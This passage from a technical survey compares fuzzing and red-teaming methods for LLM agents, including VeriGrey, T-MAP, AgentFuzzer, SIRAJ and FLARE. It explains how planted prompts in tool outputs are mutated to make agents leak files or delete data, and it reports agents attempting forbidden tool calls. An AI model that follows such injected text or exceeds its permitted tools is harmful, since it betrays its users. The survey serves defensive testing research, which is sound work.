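Testers can measure the remaining variation by mixing reruns of unmutated prompts into the campaign and checking them against the same record. If 30% of mutated runs look new and 18% of unmutated runs do too, most of the apparent discoveries come from run-to-run variation. If the two rates are equal, the novelty signal provides no evidence that the mutations have any effect.

A single campaign gives only a rough estimate. If 4 of 20 control runs look new, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 42%, at 95% confidence. Pooling control runs across campaigns makes the estimate much more precise. Zhang and colleagues ran 97 campaigns for each combination of method and model. Using 5% of the budget for control runs would add five to each campaign, or 485 in total, enough to estimate a rate of 18% to within about 3.5 points.

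Control runs also add ordinary behaviour to the record. If a transition has a 20% chance of occurring in each run without mutation, ten control runs before the first mutation have an 89% chance of recording it. For a transition with a 2% chance, that falls to 18%. Control runs therefore remove common false discoveries much more reliably than rare ones.

Comparing a mutation with its parent takes more runs. Under *AgentAssay*'s formula for comparing two rates, it takes about 13 runs of each prompt to show that a mutation raised a transition's probability from 5% to 50%, and about 147 runs of each to show an increase from 2% to 10%. These figures allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real increase. A fuzzer on a small budget can therefore recognise large effects but cannot realistically verify small ones.

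### Three verdicts and a sequential test

*AgentAssay* deals with the same uncertainty when it checks whether an agent still passes a test often enough. It runs the test n times and calculates a range of plausible values for the true pass rate, known as the Wilson interval:

```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the observed pass rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if it is entirely below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In *AgentAssay*'s example, the agent passes 90% of runs and the requirement is 85%:

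| Runs | Passed | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

These intervals were recalculated from the formula. They differ from the printed ones by up to 0.3 percentage points, which does not change any verdict, though the pass at 200 runs is very narrow.

A fuzzer could use the same rule to decide whether a prompt produces a transition in at least 20% of runs. If the transition appears in three of five reruns, the interval is 23% to 88%, so the answer is yes. If it appears in one of five, the interval is 4% to 62%, which includes 20%, so the fuzzer can't decide yet. If the transition never appears, the fuzzer needs 16 reruns to conclude that the rate is below 20%. The run that first showed the transition should not count, because the fuzzer selected the prompt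 because of that run.

The third verdict lets the fuzzer keep an uncertain prompt without treating it as proven. Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes runs when the first few are enough to decide, so *AgentAssay* also uses a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each run, the test updates a score that measures how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another, and it stops when the score crosses a limit.

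Suppose a good agent passes 90% of its runs and a bad one passes only 80%. The score starts at zero. Each pass lowers it by 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8, and each failure raises it by 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1. With a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one, the test accepts the agent if the score falls to −2.25 and rejects it if the score rises to 2.89. Testing can therefore stop after twenty passes in a row or five failures in a row.

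*AgentAssay* reports that its sequential test takes an average of 52 runs for the good agent and 34 for the bad one, while a fixed-size test takes 109. Its own formulas give about 54 runs for either agent and 190 for the fixed-size test. The formula that gives 190 is suited to comparing two agents. A standard one-sided test of one agent against a threshold needs about 102 runs, so the sequential test saves a little under half of the runs.

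In *AgentAssay*'s experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time instead of 100, or 78% fewer. But the agents passed every run, which is the easiest case, so the experiments don't show how well the test detects a drop in the pass rate. *AgentAssay* also reports that comparing several features of each trace, such as tool use and number of steps, detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time. Nobody had deliberately changed the agents, so it is unclear how many of these detections were false alarms.

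A sequential test is still attractive for a fuzzer because it detects large effects quickly. With the same error limits, a test of whether a transition occurs in 50% or 5% of runs would accept the transition after two appearances in a row and reject it after four reruns without an appearance. It would need four or five reruns on average. It has the same drawback as confirmation, because it is designed to dismiss transitions that occur in 5% of runs.

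On a budget of 100 runs, a sensible compromise is for the fuzzer to record each transition when it first appears, so that it can't count as new again, and save the trace. The fuzzer then mutates the prompt once, and mutates it further only if the transition reappears in the mutated runs. Those runs provide some of the confirmation without any extra runs, although a mutation can also destroy the effect that the fuzzer is trying to confirm.

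## Using tool-call feedback to choose which inputs to keep and mutate

Experiments with VeriGrey, Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer, provide the most direct evidence on whether tool-call feedback helps, although the fuzzer never checks whether a new tool sequence recurs. VeriGrey uses the feedback to decide which prompts to keep and how often to mutate each one, and it passes the recorded tool calls to the mutator. Other red-teaming systems use tool calls for only some of these purposes, or choose their inputs without using tool calls.

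### VeriGrey's loop

A campaign has one user task and a list of attacker goals. The loop works as follows:

1. Write a starting prompt for each attacker goal from a fixed template, run the agent on each prompt, and record the sequence of tool calls.
2. Choose a seed from the corpus and calculate its energy.
3. Have a language model rewrite the seed. The model sees the attacker's goal, a guess at the user's task, the old prompt and the tool calls that followed it.
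4. Plant the new prompt where a tool will return it, and run the agent.
5. If the run achieves an attacker goal, save it as a finding. If it fails but its tool sequence is new, add the prompt to the corpus. Otherwise, discard the prompt.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the seed's energy runs out, then go back to step 2.

The energy is one mutation each for a new tool, a new transition and a new sequence. Suppose the office assistant normally searches the mailbox, reads a file and sends an email, and three later prompts lead to these runs, in order:

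| Calls | What is new | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| search, search, read, send | A transition and the sequence | 2 |
| search, read, delete, send | A tool, two transitions and the sequence | 3 |
| search, search, search, read, send | The sequence | 1 |

A harmless repeated search therefore gets two mutations, only one fewer than a call that deletes a file. The rule measures how unfamiliar a run is but not how close it came to the attacker's goal.

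Two details of the algorithm limit what the corpus can contain. First, VeriGrey saves successful prompts as findings without adding them to the corpus, so it doesn't build on a success at an easy goal when it attempts a harder one. Second, all goals in a campaign share one record of sequences. Suppose one goal is to leak a contract and another is to leak a password file. A prompt for the first goal gets the assistant to read a file and send an email, but the email lacks the contract. Assuming VeriGrey compares tool names without their arguments, it discards any later prompt for the second goal that produces the same sequence, even if that prompt came closer to leaking the passwords than any earlier one. A separate record for each goal would avoid the problem, but the fuzzer would then keep more prompts on the same budget.

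The starting prompts already use about nine of a campaign's 100 runs, which leaves roughly ten mutations per goal.

### Results on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey and a black-box baseline with three models on all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks, for a total of 582 campaigns. A campaign ended early if every attacker goal had succeeded at least once. The score is the share of goals that succeeded at least once, averaged over campaigns:

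| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

VeriGrey did better with all three models, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The same model served as both the agent and VeriGrey's mutator, so changing the model changed both the target and the attacker. GPT-4.1's large gap could mean that it writes attacks well, is easy to attack, or both.

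The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because the baseline differs in two ways. It keeps every mutated prompt and mutates each one once, whatever the agent does, and its mutator isn't instructed to take the user's task into account.

### Separating the feedback from the mutator

An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time, helps to separate the two. Using GPT-4.1, Zhang and colleagues repeated all 97 campaigns without the feedback, and then again with the feedback but without the task-aware mutator. Together with the baseline and the full system, this gives four combinations:

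| Feedback | Mutator | Easy goals | Medium goals | Hard goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | General | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |
| Yes | General | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| No | Task-aware | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| Yes | Task-aware | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |

With the task-aware mutator, feedback raised the overall score by 11.1 points, about a third of the gap between VeriGrey and the baseline. The mutator contributed more, raising the score 21.9 points above the baseline without feedback.

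On the hard goals, feedback doubled the success rate with the task-aware mutator, from 21.6% to 43.3%, but added only 2.1 points with the general one. A likely reason is that feedback can only preserve partial progress that the mutations have already produced. If the agent ignores nearly every planted prompt, it carries out the user's task, and the few differences between runs are mostly due to chance. The comparison is approximate because the two general mutators may not use identical instructions.

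Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that hard goals take more steps, and that rewarding new tool behaviour favours prompts that lead to long sequences. This is plausible but untested. Long sequences can also come from repeated searches and failed calls, which increase a prompt's energy without bringing the attack closer to its goal.

The result for hard goals is probably not due to chance. The averages correspond to about 42 successes per 97 campaigns with feedback and 21 without, a difference that would rarely arise by chance if the campaigns were independent. However, campaigns in the same environment share attacker goals, so they are not fully independent. Each campaign also ran only once per setting.

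The ablation does not isolate which use of the feedback helped, because it changes two things at once. The fuzzer keeps every prompt instead of only those with new sequences, and it gives each prompt one mutation instead of up to three. The mutator also normally receives the seed's tool calls, and the paper does not specify whether it still did in the version without feedback. The 11.1 points could therefore come from the choice of seeds, the number of mutations per prompt, the information given to the mutator, or some combination.

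Tool-call feedback may help simply because it discards some failed rewrites and returns to older seeds. A fuzzer that keeps everything spends many runs rewriting prompts that the agent has just ignored, so even a random filter might help. A control that keeps the same share of prompts at random would test this. On ordinary programs, AFL's energy formula did no better than random energy, so VeriGrey's energy rule also needs to be compared with random energy. Each of these controls would take up to 9,700 agent runs.

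### When there is little for the feedback to detect

Zhang and colleagues also tested four defences on a random third of the user tasks. One of them, the tool filter, has a model decide before the run which tools the user's task needs, and blocks the rest. It cut VeriGrey's score from 69.7% to 17.4% and the baseline's from 41.2% to 12.8%, so VeriGrey's lead shrank from 28.5 points to 4.6. The filter removes much of the feedback because it blocks most new tools and transitions. It also makes many goals impossible, which would shrink the lead whatever feedback the fuzzer used.

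Zhang and colleagues tested ten attacker goals on Gemini CLI, all with the same bug-fixing task. VeriGrey achieved nine and the baseline six. Both achieved all five easier goals. Of the five harder ones, which involved files outside the project, VeriGrey achieved four and the baseline one. The experiment did not include a version of VeriGrey without feedback, so the task-aware mutator could account for the whole difference.

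Neither method got the agent to schedule a recurring download. The agent first needed to install a missing program, and no prompt got it to do so. VeriGrey would have kept a prompt that did if it led to a new sequence of tool calls, but the mutator never generated one.

In a third test, on the personal assistant OpenClaw, the fuzzer rewrote ten malicious skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code. The assistant followed one of the original skills and eight to ten of the rewritten ones, depending on the model. This test had no baseline or ablation, so it provides little evidence about the effect of feedback.

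### T-MAP keeps one prompt for each kind of attack

A fuzzer can also preserve variety by making prompts compete only with others of the same kind. *T-MAP* (2026) does this with MAP-Elites, a search method that Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. MAP-Elites divides the possible solutions into the cells of a grid and stores the best one found in each cell. A weak attack therefore stays in the grid until the search finds a better one for the same cell, whereas a search that keeps only the best solutions overall can end up with many versions of one attack.

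T-MAP's grid has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight categories of harm, such as leaking data or causing financial loss, and eight styles of wording. The attacker in T-MAP is the user, so the prompt goes directly to the agent instead of through a tool's output.

T-MAP first writes and runs one prompt for each cell. It then makes 100 rounds of three new prompts, in these steps:

1. Choose a parent cell whose prompt has had some success, and choose a target cell at random.
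2. Have a language model identify what worked in the parent's trace and what went wrong in the target's.
3. Have another model write a new prompt for the target cell, using this analysis and a tool-call graph built from earlier runs.
4. Run the agent on the new prompt.
5. Have a judge, also a language model, rate the run as refused, failed with an error, partly completed or fully realised.
6. Replace the target cell's prompt if the new one has a higher rating. If the ratings are equal, the judge compares the two traces and picks the one that got further.
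7. Update the graph with every transition in the run, whether or not the new prompt won its cell.

The graph has a node for each tool and one for the end of the run. Each edge stores how often the transition succeeded and failed, with short reasons for both. For the office assistant, the edge from `search_mail` to `send_mail` might have six successes and two failures, with a note that the failed emails lacked a valid address. A transition counts as a success if the step worked as intended, even if the run as a whole did no harm.

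T-MAP uses the judge's ratings to decide which prompts to keep, and uses the graph only to record which transitions between tool calls succeed or fail. Suppose a prompt leads the assistant to send an email directly after reading a file, a sequence not seen before, but the email fails with an error and the cell already holds a partly successful prompt. VeriGrey would keep the new prompt because the sequence is new. T-MAP would discard it and record the failed transition so that later prompts can avoid it.

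The two systems also favor different transitions. VeriGrey rewards transitions that no earlier run has shown, while T-MAP instructs its mutator to prefer transitions with many successes and few failures. T-MAP gets its variety from the choice of target cells, but those cells describe the harm and the wording, so two cells can hold prompts that lead to the same tool calls.

### What T-MAP's graph contributes

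The main experiment tested an agent running on GPT-5-mini in five environments: a code runner, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. On average, 57.8% of cells in T-MAP's final archives held a fully realised attack. The closest baseline, which uses the same kind of archive but doesn't analyse traces, reached 32.5%. In three repeats of each experiment, the averages work out at about 55% for T-MAP and 22% for this baseline.

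These figures describe the best of several attempts. The 300 new prompts and 64 starting prompts average 5.7 attempts per cell, and a success stays in the archive unless another success replaces it. The algorithm doesn't rerun stored prompts, so an attack that worked once by luck counts as much as one that works every time.

The paper's ablation removes the graph and leaves the rest of the system in place:

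| | Refused | Error | Partly completed | Fully realised | Distinct successful sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full T-MAP | 11.93% | 10.95% | 18.75% | 58.40% | 23.88 |
| Without the graph | 13.09% | 20.13% | 21.07% | 45.71% | 21.38 |

Without the graph, realised attacks fell by 12.7 points and errors rose by 9.2 points, while refusals hardly changed. The graph therefore seems to help mainly by steering prompts towards tool calls that run without errors. This is useful to an attacker, but it is a different benefit from finding unfamiliar behaviour.

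The drop in realised attacks is too large to be variation between runs. Judging by the three repeats, T-MAP's average over the five environments has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, if the environments vary independently. The number of distinct successful sequences fell much less, by about 10%, and *T-MAP* doesn't report how much this number varies between repeats, so this smaller drop is weak evidence that the graph increases variety.

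The graph may matter more when an agent has tools from several servers. In three set-ups that combined two or three of the environments, 46% of T-MAP's distinct sequences used tools from more than one server, compared with 14% to 23% for the baselines. *T-MAP* attributes much of this difference to the graph, but does not report cross-server sequences separately for a version without the graph.

As with VeriGrey, the mutator's quality mattered at least as much as the feedback. In the code-running environment, T-MAP realised attacks in 56.2% of cells when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote and analysed the prompts, and in 18.8% when Gemma-4-31B-IT did. Some models wrote weaker prompts, and others more often refused to write attacks.

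T-MAP's costs suggest that campaigns need not be limited to 100 runs. The full search of 364 agent runs cost about $4 in each of four environments, including the attacking models. In the fifth, the file system, it cost $13.67 because the traces were longer. At these prices, testers who use a cheap model can afford to repeat an ablation several times.

### Choosing seeds by success alone

*AGENTFUZZER* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a fuzzer can work without seeing any tool calls. The fuzzer, which later papers cite as AgentVigil, attacks agents through planted text, and its only feedback from each run is whether the attack succeeded.

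One success or failure contains very little information, so AgentFuzzer tests each prompt template on many pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. The template has blanks for the task and the goal. Its score is

```
score = successes / pairs tried + C × new successes / pairs tried
```

where a new success is a pair that no earlier template had attacked successfully, and C sets how much these count. Suppose C is 1. A template that succeeds on 6 of 20 pairs, including two new ones, scores 0.40. A template that succeeds on 7 pairs, none of them new, scores 0.35. Wang and colleagues call the set of successfully attacked pairs coverage, but it measures results, whereas code coverage and tool-call coverage measure behaviour along the way.

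AgentFuzzer keeps every mutated template in a tree that records which template came from which. To pick the next one to mutate, it adds a bonus to each score:

```
priority = score + K × √(log(total visits + 1) / visits to this template)
```

K sets the size of the bonus. A template gains a visit each time the fuzzer adds one of its descendants to the tree, and a small constant keeps the formula defined when there are no visits. The bonus shrinks as a template gains visits, so the fuzzer favours successful templates but still returns to those with few visits. AgentFuzzer picks at random among generic mutations, such as shortening, expanding or rephrasing.

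On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the benchmark's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of pairs. AgentFuzzer's starting templates reached 63%, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised this to 71%, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from a better starting corpus. The split was more even on a benchmark for web agents, with success rates of 36% for the handwritten attacks, 54% for the starting templates and 70% after fuzzing. Choosing seeds at random slowed progress on AgentDojo.

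Templates selected for success against one model may not work on another. Against GPT-4o, the best templates for o3-mini succeeded on 22% of the same AgentDojo pairs, no better than the handwritten attacks. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on 3%, compared with 12% for the handwritten attacks.

VeriGrey was not compared with AgentFuzzer itself, because AgentFuzzer's code was not available. Zhang and colleagues instead used a baseline inspired by it, but that baseline mutates every seed once, so it can't favour the successful ones as AgentFuzzer does. Their results show that tool-call feedback does better than no feedback, but not whether it does better than a well-designed search based on success alone. The answer may depend on the task. Testing a template on many pairs gives it a graded score but takes many runs. VeriGrey tests each prompt on a single user task, where success alone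 would give it no feedback to guide the search until the attack worked.

### Planning for varied tool use before the run

Testers can also request varied tool sequences before running the agent. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of an agent's tools and a category of harm. A language model lists specific harmful outcomes, such as leaking a password, and writes several tests for each, including the expected tool sequence. The prompt for each later test contains the earlier tests for that outcome and an instruction to vary either the tool sequence or the hostile content the agent encounters.

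SIRAJ generated 30 tests for each agent and category, and each set of 30 had an average of 28.4 different tool sequences. When GPT-5 wrote each test without seeing the others, the average fell to 18.3. GPT-5 also identified the sequences from the test descriptions, so these numbers measure the variety of planned calls. The agent may make different calls when a test runs, and two tests with different planned sequences may lead to the same calls.

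SIRAJ does use real traces in its next stage, where a model rewrites tests that the agent resisted, with up to three attempts. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions that differ in what the model sees. The table gives the share of initially resisted tests that eventually succeeded:

| What the rewriting model sees | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original test | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
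| Earlier rewrites as well | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Earlier rewrites and the agent's traces | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

Access to the traces added 4.9 to 7.8 points. This is cleaner evidence that execution feedback helps a mutator than VeriGrey's ablation, because nothing else changed between the last two rows. The traces include the agent's written replies as well as its tool calls, so some of the benefit may come from reading why the agent refused. SIRAJ's rewrites are also meant to preserve the planned tool sequence, so a new sequence at this stage counts as a departure from the plan rather than a discovery.

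*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines planning with feedback from runs. It builds a graph whose edges link one tool to another when the first tool's effect can meet the second's requirements. For example, creating a document makes it possible to share that document. To choose a path, the system starts from a tool that could do harm and walks backwards at random along the edges, much as ChainFuzzer (Wu and colleagues) works back from risky operations. It then writes a scenario in which an innocent request could lead the agent down that path.

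If a path causes harm, X-AgentRed looks for variations by replacing some of the path's less important tools with their neighbours in the graph. If the agent gets stuck, the system identifies the missing requirement, corrects the graph and rebuilds the steps before the obstacle. X-AgentRed therefore uses both successes and failures, whereas VeriGrey mutates only failed prompts.

In a simulation with 914 tools and four models, 19.2% of X-AgentRed's scenarios caused harm, compared with 10.5% for its rival STAC and 2.7% for another rival, TRACE. X-AgentRed also got the agents to use 41.5% of the tools, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. Jung and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and these figures compare whole systems that differ in much more than their feedback.

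### Aiming at a target or adjusting the mutators

Novelty is an indirect guide when testers already know which operation they want to reach. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, describe TrustProbe, which tests whether a malicious skill can control sensitive functions in an agent's scaffold, such as the one that runs shell commands. It first finds the chains of function calls that lead to these functions, then scores each candidate skill by how near its run came to the target:

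```
closeness = 10 / (1 + function calls remaining)
```

TrustProbe gives a run 10 points if it reaches the target and 3.3 if it stops two calls short. It adds a language model's rating of how well the skill suits the target, and subtracts a penalty for skills and paths it has already chosen often. A familiar run that gets close to the target therefore outscores an unfamiliar one that makes no progress toward it. TrustProbe found 104 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source agents.

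The distance comes from the scaffold's code, where the calls between functions are fixed. A tester could calculate a similar distance over a graph of tool calls, but it would be less reliable because the model can take a different route each time or skip steps.

FLARE, by Hui and colleagues, uses feedback to choose the type of mutation as well as the seed. It looks for ordinary failures in multi-agent systems, such as endless loops, so it leaves the user's task unchanged and mutates the model, its temperature or the order in which agents speak. If a run covers new behaviour, FLARE makes both the seed and the mutation type more likely to be chosen in later rounds; otherwise it makes both less likely. An attack fuzzer could use the same rule to find which kinds of rewriting affect the agent. Raising the temperature makes runs more varied, so FLARE may favour that mutation because of chance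 differences.

### Comparing the designs

The published scores cannot be used to rank these systems, because the agents, models, attackers and budgets all differ. A shared test would help, and *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers one. It has 46 attack scenarios in ten real applications, and its checks do not rely on the attacking tool's own report. *GreyZone* tested four red-teaming services, which succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of attempts and together succeeded in only 18 of the 46 scenarios. None of the systems discussed here was among the four.

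*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts red-teaming methods by what they retain, such as single prompts, trained attackers or archives of attacks. For fuzzing, it also matters how a system uses what it retains. Of the attack systems in the table, only VeriGrey keeps a prompt because the agent's tool calls were new. None keeps the best prompt for each transition. Doing so would combine T-MAP's grid with VeriGrey's signal and resemble how AFL picks its favoured seeds.

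| System | What it records | What decides which inputs it keeps or reuses | What decides how it mutates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGrey | The sequence of tool calls | A new sequence, if the attack failed | One to three rewrites, depending on novelty, by a model that sees the old tool calls |
| T-MAP | The full trace, plus successes and failures for each transition | The judge's rating within each of 64 cells | An analysis of two earlier traces, and the transitions that have worked before |
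| AgentFuzzer | Success or failure on each task pair | It keeps everything, and favours templates with more successes, new successes or few descendants | A random choice among five generic rewrites |
| SIRAJ | The trace of each attempt | Planned differences between the starting tests, then up to three attempts at each | A model that sees the traces of failed attempts |
| X-AgentRed | The trace, including where the agent got stuck | Harm, or an obstacle that it can repair | Swapping tools after a success, and rebuilding earlier steps after a failure |
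| TrustProbe | Calls to sensitive functions, with their arguments and the path to them | Closeness to a chosen function and suitability for it | Rules based on where the run stopped |
| FLARE | Each agent's actions and the order in which agents interact | New coverage, which makes a seed more likely to be chosen again | New coverage, which makes a type of mutation more likely to be chosen again |

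## Deciding what share of an agent's behaviour has been covered

All of these search loops can work without a measure of how much of an agent's behaviour remains unseen. But a tester who wants to report that a campaign covered 60% of an agent's behaviour, or to stop at 90%, needs to know the total amount of behaviour.

In ordinary software, the compiler can supply the total needed to calculate a coverage share, because it knows how many branches the program has. Agents have no agreed equivalent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for judging whether an agent has been tested enough, and that developers rely on project-specific judgement. For an agent, the total can come from what the developer has declared, from a language model's list of possible behaviours, or from a statistical estimate based on the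 runs so far.

### Counting what the developer has declared

The simplest declared total is the number of tools in the agent's list, which *AgentAssay* uses to measure tool coverage. This total is exact, but the office assistant can call every tool in one ordinary run.

For transitions, a tester can count every pair the tool list allows, which gives 25 for the office assistant. That total may be too high, because the assistant may never have a reason to make some of them, such as starting a run by deleting a file. If a campaign reaches 15 of the 25 transitions, the tester can't tell how many of the other ten the tests missed and how many the assistant would never make.

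Kahani and Bagherzadeh avoid part of this problem by counting only what appears in the definition of a multi-agent workflow. The edges in their graph are permissions, prohibitions and handovers between agents. The tests have to exercise every agent that the workflow can reach from its starting point, and every edge from such an agent. Each of these agents and edges counts as one obligation.

One of their examples is an airline's customer service workflow. A triage agent passes general questions to a second agent, which looks up answers, and passes seat changes to a third, which edits bookings. Both can hand the conversation back. Each of the two tools belongs to one agent and is off limits to the other two. The table shows the obligations in this workflow and in all ten workflows that Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested:

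| Criterion | What the tests must show | Airline example | Ten workflows | Result in the ten workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Each reachable agent takes part in a run | 3 | 49 | Not reported separately |
| Allowed tools | Each agent calls each tool it may use | 2 | 65 | 45 exercised (69%) |
| Restricted tools | Something puts each prohibition to the test | 4 | 248 | 23 violations (9%) |
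| Delegations | Each handover between agents occurs | 4 | 41 | 31 exercised (76%) |
| Total | | 13 | 403 | |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for two of the criteria (54 of 75 allowed tools and 36 of 48 delegations). The table above uses the figures from the paper's detailed results, and only those add up to 403 obligations.

To cover an obligation, a language model writes a user request that should lead to the required behaviour without naming the agent or tool. The test system runs the workflow with dummy tools and checks the trace. If the behaviour did not occur, the model gets feedback on what happened and writes another request, up to five in total. In one workflow, the request had to make a general assistant hand over to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three requests failed because the general assistant answered them itself, twice in Spanish. The fourth, which said that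 a transfer would be welcome, succeeded.

Most of the gaps were related to the workflow's structure. In the four workflows where every tool was at most one handover from the starting agent, the tests exercised all seven allowed tools. In three larger workflows, where a coordinator chooses among specialists, they exercised 19 of 23, and the misses were mainly where two specialists had similar jobs.

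However, 11 of the 20 misses came from a single investment workflow. Many of its uncovered edges led to objects that represent handovers, which the test system could not call as ordinary tools. No request could have covered these edges, so the declared total should not have included them. Without this workflow, the score for allowed tools rises from 69% to 78%.

All of these results come from one run with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. A covered edge is also weak evidence that the agent used the tool well. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the airline's tools return malformed data, the agents sometimes turned it into plausible answers, and the tests still passed.

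### Testing a prohibition

A run tests a prohibition only if something in it gives the agent a reason to make the forbidden call. If a customer asks about baggage, the question-answering agent has no reason to change a seat, so the run doesn't test the rule against doing so. If the absence of a forbidden call were enough, this one run could cover all four prohibitions in the airline workflow.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore require explicit evidence, such as a blocked call, a recorded refusal or an attempt to use the forbidden tool. For each prohibition, the language model writes requests designed to get the agent to use the tool. A dummy version of the tool logs any attempt and returns a refusal. The experiment counted only attempted calls, which occurred for 23 of the 248 prohibitions, in six of the ten workflows.

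This rule makes the result hard to read as coverage, because a workflow that never violated a prohibition would score 0%. The 23 are better treated as violations, and the other 225 as prohibitions that the tests failed to break. The tests also made few attempts at each one. If five independent attempts with the same chance of success all fail, that chance could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

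The count misses at least one violation. The airline workflow scored zero out of four, although its triage agent attempted a forbidden lookup. The experiment did not count the attempt because it happened during a test aimed at the seat-booking agent, but the paper's formal definition accepts evidence from any test in the suite.

The total of 248 is also debatable. Kahani and Bagherzadeh distinguish tools that a workflow forbids an agent to use from tools whose use it leaves unspecified, and only the first kind should create obligations. Yet in all ten workflows, the number of prohibitions equals the number of possible agent-tool pairs minus the number of allowed pairs. The experiment therefore seems to have treated every tool that an agent lacks as forbidden. In the original application, the agent may have no way to call such a tool, in which case a violation shows only that the agent would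 try to call it.

The number of prohibitions counted this way also grows quickly. One workflow with 12 agents and 12 tools has 132 of them, about a third of all 403 obligations in the experiment. A single percentage for the whole graph would mostly measure coverage of prohibitions, so each criterion needs its own score.

### Having a language model list the behaviours

A workflow's definition rarely lists every task each agent should perform or every order in which agents may work. FLARE has a language model infer these tasks and orders from the source code, the agents' instructions and the rules of the framework the agents run on. Hui and colleagues give the example of an application that makes short videos, where a script writer works first, then a voice actor and a graphic designer, and finally a director who assembles the video.

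The model lists the behaviours of each agent, such as the director's tasks of generating the video and ending the workflow, and separately lists the legitimate paths through the group of agents. There is only one path if the application fixes the order of work, but two if the agents can choose, because the voice actor and the graphic designer can go in either order.

After a run, a language model reads the log and matches the events in it to the listed behaviours and paths. Intra-agent coverage is the share of listed behaviours that have occurred, and inter-agent coverage is the share of listed paths. When a run does not match a path exactly, FLARE relaxes the comparison, for example by merging consecutive messages or reordering independent steps. Reordering could make the path count less precise, because the two paths in the video application differ only in the order of two independent steps.

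Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines, all built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework:

| Coverage | FLARE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent | 96.9% | 87.4% (Frelatage, a conventional Python fuzzer) |
| Intra-agent | 91.1% | 90.1% (LLM-Fuzzer, adapted to vary the user's request) |

The baselines' high scores suggest that the totals are too easy to reach. The inter-agent average corresponds to full coverage in 15 applications and half coverage in one. When the list contains only one path, a single successful run gives 100% coverage, and the metric can no longer guide the fuzzer.

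The intra-agent lists are longer, but they include three kinds of anomaly: an agent that produces nothing for three turns, one that carries on after the work is finished, and one that acts outside its role. With the anomalies excluded, FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer both covered 100% of the behaviours in every application. FLARE's score is therefore below 100% only because the lists include anomalies, which a system that worked perfectly would never show.

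A language model both lists the behaviours and decides which ones occurred in each run, so its mistakes can raise or lower the score. If it leaves a behaviour off the list, no test can reveal the omission. If it credits a run with a behaviour that did not occur, that behaviour is counted as covered without having been tested. Human reviewers checked the specifications that FLARE uses to recognise failures and found 61 of 64 parts correct, but Hui and colleagues report no similar check of the behaviour lists or of how runs are matched to them.

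The published scores suggest that the lists varied. For one application, a company research tool, intra-agent coverage was 85.7% for FLARE, 92.3% for LLM-Fuzzer and 81.8% for a third baseline, PythonFuzz. No single list of fewer than 100 behaviours could produce all three percentages, so the model probably wrote a different list for each fuzzer. If it did, a difference of one percentage point between two fuzzers means very little.

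When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, inter-agent coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6%, and intra-agent coverage fell from 91.4% to 81.6%. (The 91.4% comes from the detailed results and differs slightly from the headline figure.) Statement and branch coverage, which don't rely on a model's judgement, rose slightly. The most likely explanation is that Gemini listed or matched behaviours differently, though the runs also varied.

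It is also unclear which system the percentage applies to. FLARE mutates the agents' set-up instead of the user's request. A path counts as covered even if it appears only after FLARE has switched an agent to another model, and the developer may never release that version. Because FLARE plants no hostile text, high coverage does not show how the agents respond to an attack.

FLARE reported 56 failures of agent behaviour and five crashes. In 25 of the behavioural failures, an agent performed its task wrongly. For example, an agent that had to analyse property listings in Rome used data for Milan. Another 16 involved tools, 11 involved ending the run too early or too late, and four involved agents acting in the wrong order. The baselines found between two and six crashes each, but they had no oracle that could recognise failures of agent behaviour.

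### Estimating what no run has shown

A statistical estimate of coverage does not require a list of every possible behaviour. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing to an ecological survey. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest will miss many species, but they can estimate how many from the number of species they caught only once or twice. For an agent, each run corresponds to a catch, and each distinct sequence of tool calls can count as a species.

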